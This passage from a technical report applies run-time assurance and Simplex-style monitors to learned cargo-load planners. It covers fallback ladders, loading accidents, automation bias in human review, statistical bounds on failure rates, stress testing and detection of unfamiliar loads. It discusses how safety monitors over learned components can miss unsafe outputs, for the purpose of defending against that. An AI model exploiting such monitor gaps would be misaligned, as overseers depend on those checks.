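ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for this approach, which it calls run-time assurance. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but notes that it may also suit aviation ground systems. It also notes that a person may act as the fallback. The parts of a run-time assurance system have natural counterparts in load planning.

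| Part in F3269 | Duty | Counterpart in load planning |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the work without full assurance | Learned planner |
| Input manager | Screens data and tests their consistency | Weighing, plausibility tests and position scans |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects the source of the output | Plan checker with a timer |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output | Release step that issues one plan and withdraws all others |
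| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | Fallback |

The rule about a single output applies to cargo as well as files. In a case summarised in ATSB's *Loading related*, a pilot rejected a unit load device before it went into the forward hold. Nobody made its status clear to the ground team, so it went back to the area for outgoing freight. Loaders later put it in the aft hold, and the crew flew to Melbourne unaware that it was aboard. A rejection should therefore cancel the old plan on every screen and printout, and staff should tag rejected cargo and keep it separate.

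F3269 also requires designers to work out where the protection applies. If $D_{F,i}$ is the set of situations that fallback $i$ can handle and $D_{M,j}$ the set that monitor $j$ can judge, the protected set is

$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{F,i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M,j}\Big)$$

and the complex function may run only inside it. Suppose an airline's solver has no rules for dangerous goods, and nobody on the night shift can plan them by hand. If its only other fallback is to stop loading, the airline has to accept in advance that a rejected load of this kind will wait until morning. Otherwise it should not give such loads to the learned planner at night, even though the checker could judge the plan.

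Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, doubt that a monitor can detect every failure of a trained component under all operating conditions, partly because a safe output is hard to define. This is easier in load planning, where the list of limits defines a safe output, but the monitor could still pass an unsafe plan if a limit were missing or a weight were wrong.

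In the original architecture, engineers must verify the fallback before use. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has checked would keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step, the backup controller proposes a new sequence that begins with the action the main controller wants. If the new sequence passes the monitor's check, it replaces the stored one and the system takes that action. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system follows the stored sequence. The proof of safety is by induction, since the system starts with a safe sequence and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one. In simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart even though the neural networks steering them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

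Every fallback plan must pass the same checker as the learned planner's own plans, whether a repair program, a solver or an experienced loadmaster produced it. If the checker has failed, the operator needs a second approved program or has to stop.

### The fallback ladder

A fallback ladder orders the options from quickest to most disruptive. The hand-planning times below are those reported earlier for a 40-unit freighter and the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan. The time for adapting an old plan is an estimate, and each operator should measure its own.

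| Step | When to use it | Time to a new plan | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the plan | Small breach, input data confirmed | Seconds | A tested swap program with limits tighter than the real ones |
| Run a conventional solver | Repair fails, or the learned planner is late or faulty | Seconds to minutes | A separate installation that models every limit |
| Adapt an approved plan | Solver unavailable, cargo close to an earlier load | A few minutes | A library of plans, each with a tested range of weights |
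| Hand over to a human planner | No software plan passes, or the software is down | 15 minutes for 40 units, over three hours for 3,000 containers | Charts, current data, practice, and authority to leave cargo behind |
| Stop loading | Time runs out, the data are in doubt, or the carrier behaves oddly | None, if the present state is stable | A checked stable state and someone with authority to delay departure |

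A step is worth starting only if the time to plan, check and move the cargo is shorter than the time left. With 15 minutes left, there is time for a repair that takes one minute to calculate and check and ten minutes to carry out, but not for a manual plan that takes 15 minutes.

The cause of the rejection matters as much as the time. If a recorded weight is wrong, the first four steps will all produce plans for the wrong load, so the operator should stop and correct the data first. Each extra attempt also gives the checker another chance to pass a bad plan.

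An incident in Queensland in 2020 shows how a repair can fail after passing its check. According to the ATSB's *Aircraft loading and in-flight controllability issue involving Fairchild SA227, VH-HPE* (2021), the pilot of a small freighter at Townsville found that the planned load put the centre of gravity too far aft. The pilot and a ground handler agreed to move 126 kg from the third compartment to the nose. The handler moved the freight about 15 minutes before the scheduled departure, judging its weight by feel because there were no scales at the aircraft. The nose was full with only 65 kg in it, but the pilot's revised sheet showed 126 kg and passed the check.

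The aircraft flew to Rockhampton with its centre of gravity within limits, though further aft than the sheet indicated. Extra freight loaded there moved the centre of gravity behind the rear limit. On take-off, the nose rose without input from the pilot, who had to push forward on the controls for much of the flight to Brisbane. The repair program should therefore account for each compartment's volume as well as its weight limit, and the checker should run again on what the loaders actually moved.

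A conventional solver can develop faults while in reserve. TSB's *Aviation Investigation Report A96O0030* describes a Canadian case in which an aircraft's tail struck the runway on take-off with the centre of gravity far aft. An error in a recently modified loading program and incomplete validation of the changes both contributed. An operator should run the reserve solver in the background on real loads every day and send its plans to the checker.

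Adapting an old plan is safe only within a calculated range of changes. For the small aircraft, the central plan remains feasible if each of the five pallets is within 400 kg of its original weight. If all five are 400 kg heavier, the total mass reaches 82,000 kg. The balance limits alone would allow a change of about 900 kg per pallet. The 400 kg range assumes the same fuel and empty aircraft, so the checker still has to test the day's actual load.

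A familiar plan may no longer be suitable when conditions change. The car carrier Hoegh Osaka heeled more than 40° after leaving Southampton and drifted onto a sandbank. gCaptain reports that the ship's usual sequence of ports had changed but its cargo plan had not, and that nobody calculated the ship's stability before departure.

Human planners also need the checker. In 2004, a load master in Oslo mixed up a Korean Air Boeing 747's centre of gravity, given in per cent, and its balance index. The aircraft took off with its centre of gravity at 37.8%, against a rear limit of 33%, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Tailstrike Serious incident Boeing 747-4B5F HL7467, Tuesday 21 September 2004*. The load master, the supervisors and the commander all missed the mistake, which a recalculation from the weights and positions would have caught.

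### When stopping is unsafe

A fallback is easier for cargo than for a moving vehicle because departure can usually wait. A self-driving car has to reach the side of the road before it can stop. A group of fast fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at all, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that they fly in circles that do not cross. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the trusted controller as typically performing simple halt procedures or other basic safe operations, and halting is enough for a ship or aircraft if loading has not begun.

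Stopping may not be enough once loading has begun. In June 2011, the container ship Deneb capsized at its berth in Algeciras. Ships Monthly's *Container ship capsizes* reports that stability problems had stopped loading 12 hours earlier, and that two tugs could not hold the ship in position. The Mona capsized at the dock in Sharjah in 2017 while taking on containers, according to the Federal Authority for Land and Maritime Transport's *Ship capsizes during container loading operations* (2017).

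The Nautical Institute's *Capsize whilst Loading* (2011) describes a master who halted loading for about ten minutes after seeing the ship roll heavily as a crane lifted a 20.8-tonne container. The chief officer moved the planned stow from the second tier in one bay to the bottom tier in the next, and loading resumed. The ship still capsized while a crane was lifting the third-to-last container.

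Lowering one 20.8-tonne container by a tier of 2.6 m was far too small a change. The deck cargo's vertical moment, its weight times its height, was about 14,538 tonne-metres at the time of the accident, against 9,590 in the approved condition. Lowering the container removes 54 tonne-metres, about 1% of the excess. Doing the same for all 20 or so containers still on the quay, if each weighed as much, would have removed only about a fifth of the excess. The crew needed a full stability calculation, but their calculation used the wrong height for cement in the holds and ignored free surface.

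The ship was using its own crane, which made the lift itself dangerous. While a container hangs from a crane, its weight acts at the top of the crane's arm. Take an invented ship of 4,000 tonnes with its centre of gravity 6 m above the keel and the tip of its crane 25 m above it. Lifting 20.8 tonnes from the quay raises the centre of gravity by

$$\frac{20.8 \times (25-6)}{4{,}020.8} = 0.10 \text{ m}$$

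and reduces GM by about the same amount, two-thirds of the general minimum of 0.15 m. Lifting a container off the deck to lighten the ship has a similar effect, so unloading isn't automatically a safe way back. The checker has to test the state during each lift as well as after it.

An aircraft can tip over while loaders undo a rejected plan. Suppose all five pallets of the aft plan are on board the small aircraft when the checker rejects the plan because the aircraft would be out of balance in flight. The aircraft won't tip if the loaders start at the tail, but if they take off the two front pallets first, the centre of gravity moves to 1,554,000/74,500 = 20.86 m, behind the main wheels at 20.8 m, and the aircraft tips onto its tail.

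An Airbus A300 freighter tipped in much this way at Abu Dhabi in 2014. According to GCAA's *Aircraft Tail-Tipping* (2014), the ramp team was removing the last pallet from the forward hold while cargo for the next airport remained in the aft hold. The team had moved units forward on the main deck without locking them, and these slid back as the nose rose. The loadmaster had left before unloading was complete, and the ramp teams had changed shift with only a brief handover ten minutes before the aircraft tipped. Anyone who stops loading therefore has to lock the cargo already on board and tell the next shift what state the aircraft is in.

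The stored sequence of Mehmood and colleagues suggests a rule for both carriers. Before each lift, the operator should have a checked sequence ready that leads from the state after that lift to a stable stopping point. If the next instruction is late or fails its check, the crew follows the stored sequence. Under this rule, a fallback plan made partway through loading consists of an arrangement and a safe order of moves from the present state.

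Delay also costs money, and people under pressure to depart may skip a step. A British investigation of a 2007 container collapse found that rapid loading left ships' officers minimal time to check the load and its effect on stability, according to gCaptain's *11 Killed as Containership Sinks Off Eastern China*. Operators can reduce the pressure by setting a cut-off for late cargo early enough to allow for the slowest fallback they intend to use. Authority to delay departure should lie with someone whose performance targets don't include punctuality.

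### Capacity

Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor can trivially achieve safety by rejecting everything. An airline whose checker did this would ground all its aircraft. The fallback therefore needs enough capacity for the expected rejections and for a sudden surge.

Suppose an airline makes 200 plans a day and the checker rejects 2% of them, or four a day on average. If all four need to be planned by hand, at 15 minutes each, the work takes one hour of staff time. Even if rejections are independent, there will be more than four on 37% of days, and nine or more on about 2% of days, or seven days a year. One trained person on duty could handle nine in a day if they don't arrive together.

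Suppose a data fault causes the checker to reject all 200 plans in one morning. Redoing them by hand would take 50 hours. Two planners could produce 48 plans in six hours, so 152 flights would not leave on time. To produce all 200 in that time, the airline would need nine planners working without a break, each with a workstation and access to correct data.

The remedy depends on the cause, so hiring nine planners may not be the best answer. If a new version of the learned planner is at fault, the conventional solver can take over all 200 loads, provided the airline has tested it at that volume. If the weight records are wrong, the airline would need scales, an earlier copy of the data or a separate feed, as well as a list of which flights to save first. If someone has mistyped a limit in the checker, the plans may be sound, but staff have to find and correct the error before releasing any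 of them.

Rejections in quick succession suggest a shared cause. If 2% of plans are rejected, each independently of the others, the chance that three given consecutive plans are all rejected is 1 in 125,000. At 200 plans a day, that would happen less than once a year on average, so three rejections in a row should trigger an investigation before staff start replanning.

The operator also has to decide when the learned planner may resume. Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the backup stays in control permanently in the traditional design, and they add a way to return control to the learned planner. ASTM also requires a way to switch back but advises designers to prevent frequent switching. The learned planner can reasonably handle the next flight after one rejected plan, but if several plans in a row are rejected, someone should find the cause before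 it resumes.

### What human review catches

Many operators have a person review every plan before release, even if the checker has passed it. Experiments on comparable tasks suggest that such reviews miss many errors. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time.

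Experience only partly protects people from accepting a wrong suggestion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so in 80% and 20% of cases. Like a loadmaster looking at a finished plan, the radiologists saw a plausible answer to a question they could have answered themselves.

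Errors that get past a good checker are also rare. At the invented rate used earlier, one accepted bad plan in 100,000, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each plan would work about 8,300 hours for each bad one. If the reviewer caught 46% of the bad plans, each catch would take about 18,000 hours, or roughly ten working years. The real catch rate would probably be lower, because bad plans were far more common in the experiment.

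The better argument for human review is what people notice outside the plan. The ground handler at Rockhampton saw that the freighter was sitting "tail heavy". The master in the Nautical Institute's case saw the ship roll. A dispatcher found the fault in TUI's reservation system after noticing a woman listed as a child. None of them found the problem by rereading a finished plan. A reviewer's time is therefore better spent at the ship or aircraft, comparing draughts, tank levels, passengers or pallets with what the plan predicts. The reviewer should write down each observation before seeing the predicted value.

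People also lose skills that they stop using. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

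A good fallback ladder makes this problem worse for load planners. If repair and the solver resolve nine rejections out of ten, only about 146 of the airline's 1,460 rejections a year reach a person. Shared among 20 planners, that is about seven hand plans each, too few to stay fast. To keep in practice, each planner could plan one real load by hand every week and submit it to the checker, with the software's plan hidden until afterwards. This takes 15 minutes a week and shows the airline how long hand planning currently takes and how often the result passes. Staff need a separate drill for surges, in which they receive a full morning's cargo with the learned planner switched off and some of the weights deliberately wrong.

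## Finding and bounding rare failures

An unsafe plan that the checker accepts is more dangerous than one it rejects, because the loaders will carry it out instead of using the fallback. An assessor needs to estimate how often this happens and to find cases of it, which require different tests. To estimate the rate, the assessor tests loads drawn at random from the kind the operator carries. Testing awkward loads that are likely to cause trouble finds cases faster, but it doesn't give an estimate of the failure rate, even if a long search finds nothing.

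Here, a failure means an unsafe plan that passes every check. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, define reliability as the probability that the system plans and carries out a response to each request before its deadline, so a late plan counts as a failure, as a wrong one does. For cargo, it is better to count late plans separately because they go to the fallback.

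### What a clean test run shows

If each load has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others, then n loads in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In classical statistics, "95% confidence" means only that if the true rate were higher than this, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires some view of which rates were likely before the test.

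| Loads without a failure | 95% bound on the failure rate | Time at 1,000 loads a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | under an hour |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 months |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 82 years |

The ship experiments of van Twiller and colleagues use 30 voyages in each test set, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure on almost one voyage in ten. An operator that makes 100,000 plans a year and will accept one unsafe plan a century needs a failure rate of no more than one in 10 million, which is the last row of the table.

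If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 loads. Developers may prefer to repair the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing.

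### The 1993 arguments

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot show the reliability that the most critical software needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

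Removing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after its first repair to 0.08% after its sixth. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which assigns the unknown failure rate a probability distribution and updates it as results arrive. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another t hours. By the same reasoning, a planner that has handled 30,000 loads without failing has an even chance of handling the next 30,000 without failing.

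They also examine other kinds of evidence, such as a development method's track record. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 86% after five successes. A good method and a failure-free test together support a stronger claim than either alone, but in their view not a dramatically stronger one. An assessor who claims a median life of a million hours after a thousand hours of failure-free testing must have held nearly the same belief before the test.

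This argument applies only partly to load planners. Butler and Finelli point out that testing becomes feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested much faster than real time. If their system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. They set this case aside because real-time systems such as flight controls do not fit it, but a load planner does, since it runs once per departure and can be tested without waiting for the ship to sail.

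They warn, however, that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. If planning and a full independent calculation took one minute per load, 30 million loads would occupy one computer for 57 years, or 100 computers for about seven months. That is expensive but possible. The 82 years in the table apply only to evidence from real departures. Going faster requires somebody to invent 30 million loads that resemble real ones, including their wrong labels.

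According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level, even though it states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference builds on Littlewood and Strigini's point that a strong claim needs a strong prior belief. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor must state a complete distribution of possible failure rates, and few people could defend every detail of one. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only one or two statements they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in a million." The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer.

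Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derive the result for self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the larger rate that the test should rule out. When no failures occur, the least favourable distribution has two points. It gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε, so that a good system is as likely to fail as the belief allows. It gives the rest to a rate just above p, so that a bad system has the best possible chance of passing. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

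$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For a load planner, setting ε to 1 in a million, p to 1 in 10,000 and C to 95% gives the number of clean loads needed.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean loads needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | none |

The classical method requires 30,000 regardless of prior confidence. The same pattern holds for cars. To show that a car causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The conservative Bayesian method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

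The last row of the table calls for caution because at 95% prior confidence the tests contribute nothing, and the whole claim depends on whatever justified the 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. For a plan checker, the evidence could include a formal proof of its arithmetic and the service record of earlier checkers, but it should not include a supplier's general confidence in its engineers. The method also never supports a claim stricter than ε, however long the test.

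If the assessor also assumes that no planner could fail less often than once in a billion loads, a single failure raises the requirement at 90% prior confidence from 7,500 loads to about 123,000. Under the distribution that is then least favourable, good planners almost never fail, so one failure is strong evidence that this planner is not a good one.

Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper shows that a prior chosen for convenience can understate how much testing a system needs. In their example, the assessor wants a 99% probability that the system will handle its next 46 demands without a failure. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the assessor must first see 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only three coarse statements from that prior and assumes the worst about everything else, the number rises to 46,861.

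None of this overturns the 1993 arguments. Even with 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in a billion, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million still takes 7.5 million failure-free loads, or 21 years at 1,000 a day. The method does make explicit how many failure-free loads are needed under each prior belief, which a sceptical assessor can then dispute.

### What invalidates the count

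All of these figures depend on each load being as likely in the test as in service. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) makes this an explicit condition for statistical testing. If 2% of an airline's loads include oversized cargo and the test set has none, the test alone cannot rule out that the planner fails on all of them, so the bound on the overall failure rate can't be below 2%. A separate test of 600 oversized loads without a failure would cap the failure rate among them at 1 in 200, and their contribution to the overall rate at 1 in 10,000.

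Dependence between trials can be hard to see. A developer might take 300 real flights, make 100 slight variants of each and report 30,000 tests. If the variants of a flight nearly always pass or fail together, the test has closer to 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which every result repeats the first. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

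They also let the assessor hold a small doubt about independence. With a 5% prior probability that successive results are positively correlated, conservative confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean run could mean either that the system is excellent or that the tests cannot reveal its failures, and extending the run does not show which. The tests might be too easy, or the program that judges the results might miss some failures. A belief that the system may have no faults at all stops the fall, but confidence still has an upper limit. By the formula in their companion paper, an assessor who is 70% sure that the system has no faults and has the same 5% doubt about independence can never exceed about 93% confidence. Inspecting how the developers made the tests might remove that doubt, which more clean runs cannot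 do.

The test oracle, the program that judges the test results, can also share the checker's faults. If the oracle is the checker itself, the test will never record an accepted unsafe plan, because the oracle classifies every accepted plan as safe. If the oracle recognises only half of the unsafe plans, the true bound is twice the calculated one. Testers can estimate the oracle's miss rate by giving it plans they have deliberately made unsafe. If it catches 60 out of 60, the 95% bound on its miss rate is 4.9%, but only for the kinds of fault they planted.

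Retraining changes the system under test. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, treat a network retrained on data from service as a new model that replaces the old one. Old evidence still has some value if the assessor has grounds to think the new version is no worse, and Zhao and colleagues give a formula for how much. If a planner's old version passed 7,500 loads under the 90% belief in the table, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 2,100 clean loads of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 19,000, more than the 7,500 needed to assess it from scratch. It needs more because starting from scratch assumes 90% confidence in the new version itself, which is a stronger belief than 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

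Choosing among versions can invalidate a test even without retraining. Cima and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate several models on the test set must control the process carefully, or the guarantees no longer hold. Suppose 20 versions each fail on 1 load in 10,000, and each is tested on its own random sample of 30,000 loads. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will show none. The developer would then release that version with a certificate that its true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

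Failure records also need to distinguish types of error. A checker can accept an unsafe plan or reject a safe one, and a log entry that reads only "checker error" doesn't show which happened. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies an equivalent monitor in a car. In one of its cases, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An analysis that accounts for the type of error requires about a thousand times as many further correct decisions to restore confidence as one that ignores it.

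For cars, it is also hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary, because braking changes what happens next. An analyst can judge a rejected load plan more easily by recalculating it later, so the operator needs to keep every rejected plan with its input data and the software version.

### Importance sampling

Rare breaches are also hard to observe in simulation. With pallets of 3,000, 2,500, 4,000, 5,500 and 5,000 kg arranged from front to back, the small aircraft's centre of gravity at take-off is at 20.35 m, 0.05 m inside the rear limit. Weight errors of the size assumed earlier give it a standard deviation of about 0.013 m, so the limit is 3.85 standard deviations away. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true centre of gravity lies beyond the limit about 6 times in 100,000. A simulation with 10,000 random sets of errors has a 55% chance of showing no breach. One breach would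 give an estimated rate of 10 in 100,000, and two would give 20 in 100,000.

Importance sampling draws the errors from a different distribution, in which breaches are common, and then corrects for the change. Here, one can move the middle of the bell curve from zero to the limit, μ = 0.05 m, so that half of the draws are breaches. Each breach then counts as a small fraction instead of 1. The fraction is the density of that error under the real curve divided by its density under the shifted one. For an error of x metres and a standard deviation σ, it is

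$$w(x) = \exp\left(\frac{\mu^2 - 2\mu x}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The table works through five invented draws.

| Error drawn | Breach? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 cm | no | 0 |
| 4.4 cm | no | 0 |
| 5.2 cm | yes | 0.000339 |
| 5.8 cm | yes | 0.000058 |
| 6.6 cm | yes | 0.000005 |
| Average | | 0.00008 |

Five draws give an estimate of 8 in 100,000, which is the right order of magnitude. With 10,000 draws, the average is close to 6 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 2%. Ordinary sampling would need about 38 million draws to reach the same standard error.

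A table of the normal distribution gives the same answer without simulation. The method becomes useful when the verdict depends on the weights through a planner, a repair step and a checker that no formula describes. The simulation must then shift the pallet weights themselves. In the most likely combination of errors that reaches the limit, the pallets at 28 m and 24 m are about 290 kg and 170 kg too heavy, while those at 12 m and 16 m are about 115 kg and 40 kg too light. Centring the draws on that combination produces many breaches while keeping them realistic.

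The result is accurate only if the assumed errors are. If the standard deviation were 0.016 m instead of 0.013 m, breaches would be 15 times as frequent, and a precise simulation of the wrong distribution would not reveal the mistake. Causes left out of the simulation can also account for most breaches. If loaders made a dangerous swap of two pallets on one flight in 10,000, swaps would cause more breaches than all the weight errors together.

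A shift can also move draws away from some failures. If the checker has a fault that affects only very light loads, draws centred on heavy rear pallets will almost never trigger it, yet the reported standard error will be small. Mixing in draws from the unshifted distribution and from several other shifts reduces this risk.

### Searching for loads that fail

In a large planner, nobody knows beforehand which combination of events leads to a failure. Adaptive stress testing is a way to search for it, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It treats the disturbances as moves in a game. For a ship, one move might be a late booking, a wrong container weight or a tank that is less full than the records show. A search program, often one that uses reinforcement learning, chooses the moves one after another and earns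 a score made of three parts:

- a large bonus if the sequence ends in a failure;
- a penalty for the margin that remains if it does not;
- the logarithm of each move's probability, which makes unlikely moves costly.

The third part keeps the search from returning implausible failures. On the aircraft plan above, a single error of about 520 kg in the rearmost pallet also brings the centre of gravity to the limit. But that error is more than five standard deviations, and about 400 times less likely than the spread of smaller errors already described, so the search should prefer the spread. The search outputs a likely path to failure, which engineers can study and use to decide where to centre importance sampling. It does not give a failure rate, and a better search might have found a likelier path.

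A program can also search for loads that cause the planner to fail. It starts from a real cargo list, makes small changes such as moving weight between containers or altering a destination, and keeps the changes that bring the planner closer to failing. To find unsafe plans that the checker accepts, the program should favour loads for which the checker calculates a large margin but a second, more complete calculation gives a small one.

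Such a search needs loads whose feasibility is known, because the planner is right to produce no plan when no feasible one exists. One way to get these loads is to start from a plan. The small aircraft's central plan tolerates changes of up to 400 kg per pallet, so every load in that range has at least one feasible plan. If the planner cannot find a feasible plan for one of these loads, it has failed.

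Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2022) used the same principle in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They tested networks that solve logic puzzles and find short round trips, altering the problems so that the correct answer was still known without running a solver. The networks did not generalise well to small changes. Cruder changes can also expose failures. The extra port left *AI2STOW* with no feasible plans under gradual projection, and unfamiliar problems revealed the minus-sign error in one of Green and colleagues' solvers.

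Engineers should add every load that causes a failure to a permanent test set. They must not count these loads when computing a statistical bound on the failure rate, because the loads were found by searching for hard cases. Passing the permanent set after a repair shows only that the planner handles those loads.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test can find some faults without a second program to supply the right answer. It changes the input in a way that must change the output predictably, then compares the two outputs. The simplest such test for cargo reverses the order of the pallets. The small aircraft's empty centre of gravity is at 20 m and its cargo positions are symmetrical about that point, so reversing the pallets must reflect the loaded centre of gravity about 20 m. The aft plan gives 20.4 m, so the reversed plan must give 19.6 m. If a checker returns 19.7 m for the reversed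 plan, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

On a ship with a symmetrical hull and tanks, swapping port and starboard must reverse the list and leave GM unchanged. Other relations are just as easy to write:

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| List the same items in a different order | Same verdict and margins from the checker |
| Replace one item with two halves in the same place | Same centre of gravity |
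| Add weight exactly at the centre of gravity | Same centre of gravity, larger total |
| Move a container up one tier | Smaller GM |
| Loosen a limit | No accepted plan becomes a rejected one |

A tester can run these tests on millions of random loads without working out the correct answers, but they miss faults that preserve the symmetry. For example, if the checker uses 50,000 kg for the empty aircraft instead of 60,000 kg, it calculates the centre of gravity as 20.46 m for the aft plan and 19.54 m for its mirror image. Both are wrong, but they are still reflections of each other, so the test passes. The mirror also has to include everything that affects the result. The small aircraft's fuel sits at 19 m, so the in-flight test passes only if the tester also moves the tank to 21 m.

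A checker that gives two verdicts for one plan has a fault. A learned planner, however, may well produce a different plan when the cargo list is reordered, and both plans may be safe. This difference is not in itself a failure, but it is worth investigating because a planner that is sensitive to irrelevant details may fail on some orderings.

### Recognising unfamiliar loads

A test result applies to loads like those in the test, so the operator needs a way to notice when a load is different. Cima and colleagues write that performance guarantees require input data to fit the distribution identified during development. The usual tool is a detector that scores how unusual each input is. Here, it would send the most unusual loads to the conventional solver or a human planner.

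Range checks on single quantities are a start, but they miss odd combinations. Imagine that the total cargo on past flights averaged 20,000 kg with a standard deviation of 1,000 kg, and the heaviest pallet averaged 5,500 kg with a standard deviation of 300 kg. The two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. Today's load totals 18,500 kg and has a pallet of 5,950 kg. Each figure is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average, which is unremarkable. A standard measure of joint distance, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account:

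$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25}{0.36} = 22.5$$

where z₁ and z₂ are the two deviations, −1.5 and +1.5, and ρ is the correlation. If past loads follow a joint bell curve, only about one in 77,000 is this unusual.

Measured miss rates come mostly from image recognition. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2018) compares a simple detector with an improved one, both set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. In one comparison, the simple detector also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar pictures, and the improved one accepted 4.3%. The unfamiliar pictures came from a different collection, whereas an unfamiliar load may differ from familiar ones only in one class of dangerous goods, so these rates should not be applied to cargo.

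An operator can measure the miss rate directly by leaving a whole kind of cargo out of the detector's data, such as every load with vehicles, and then counting how many of those loads the detector flags. If it flags 100 out of 100, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for vehicles is 3%. The test gives little evidence about kinds of cargo that nobody thought to leave out. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar loads would also raise false alarms, sending ten of an airline's 200 daily plans to the fallback, more than twice the four that the checker was assumed to reject.

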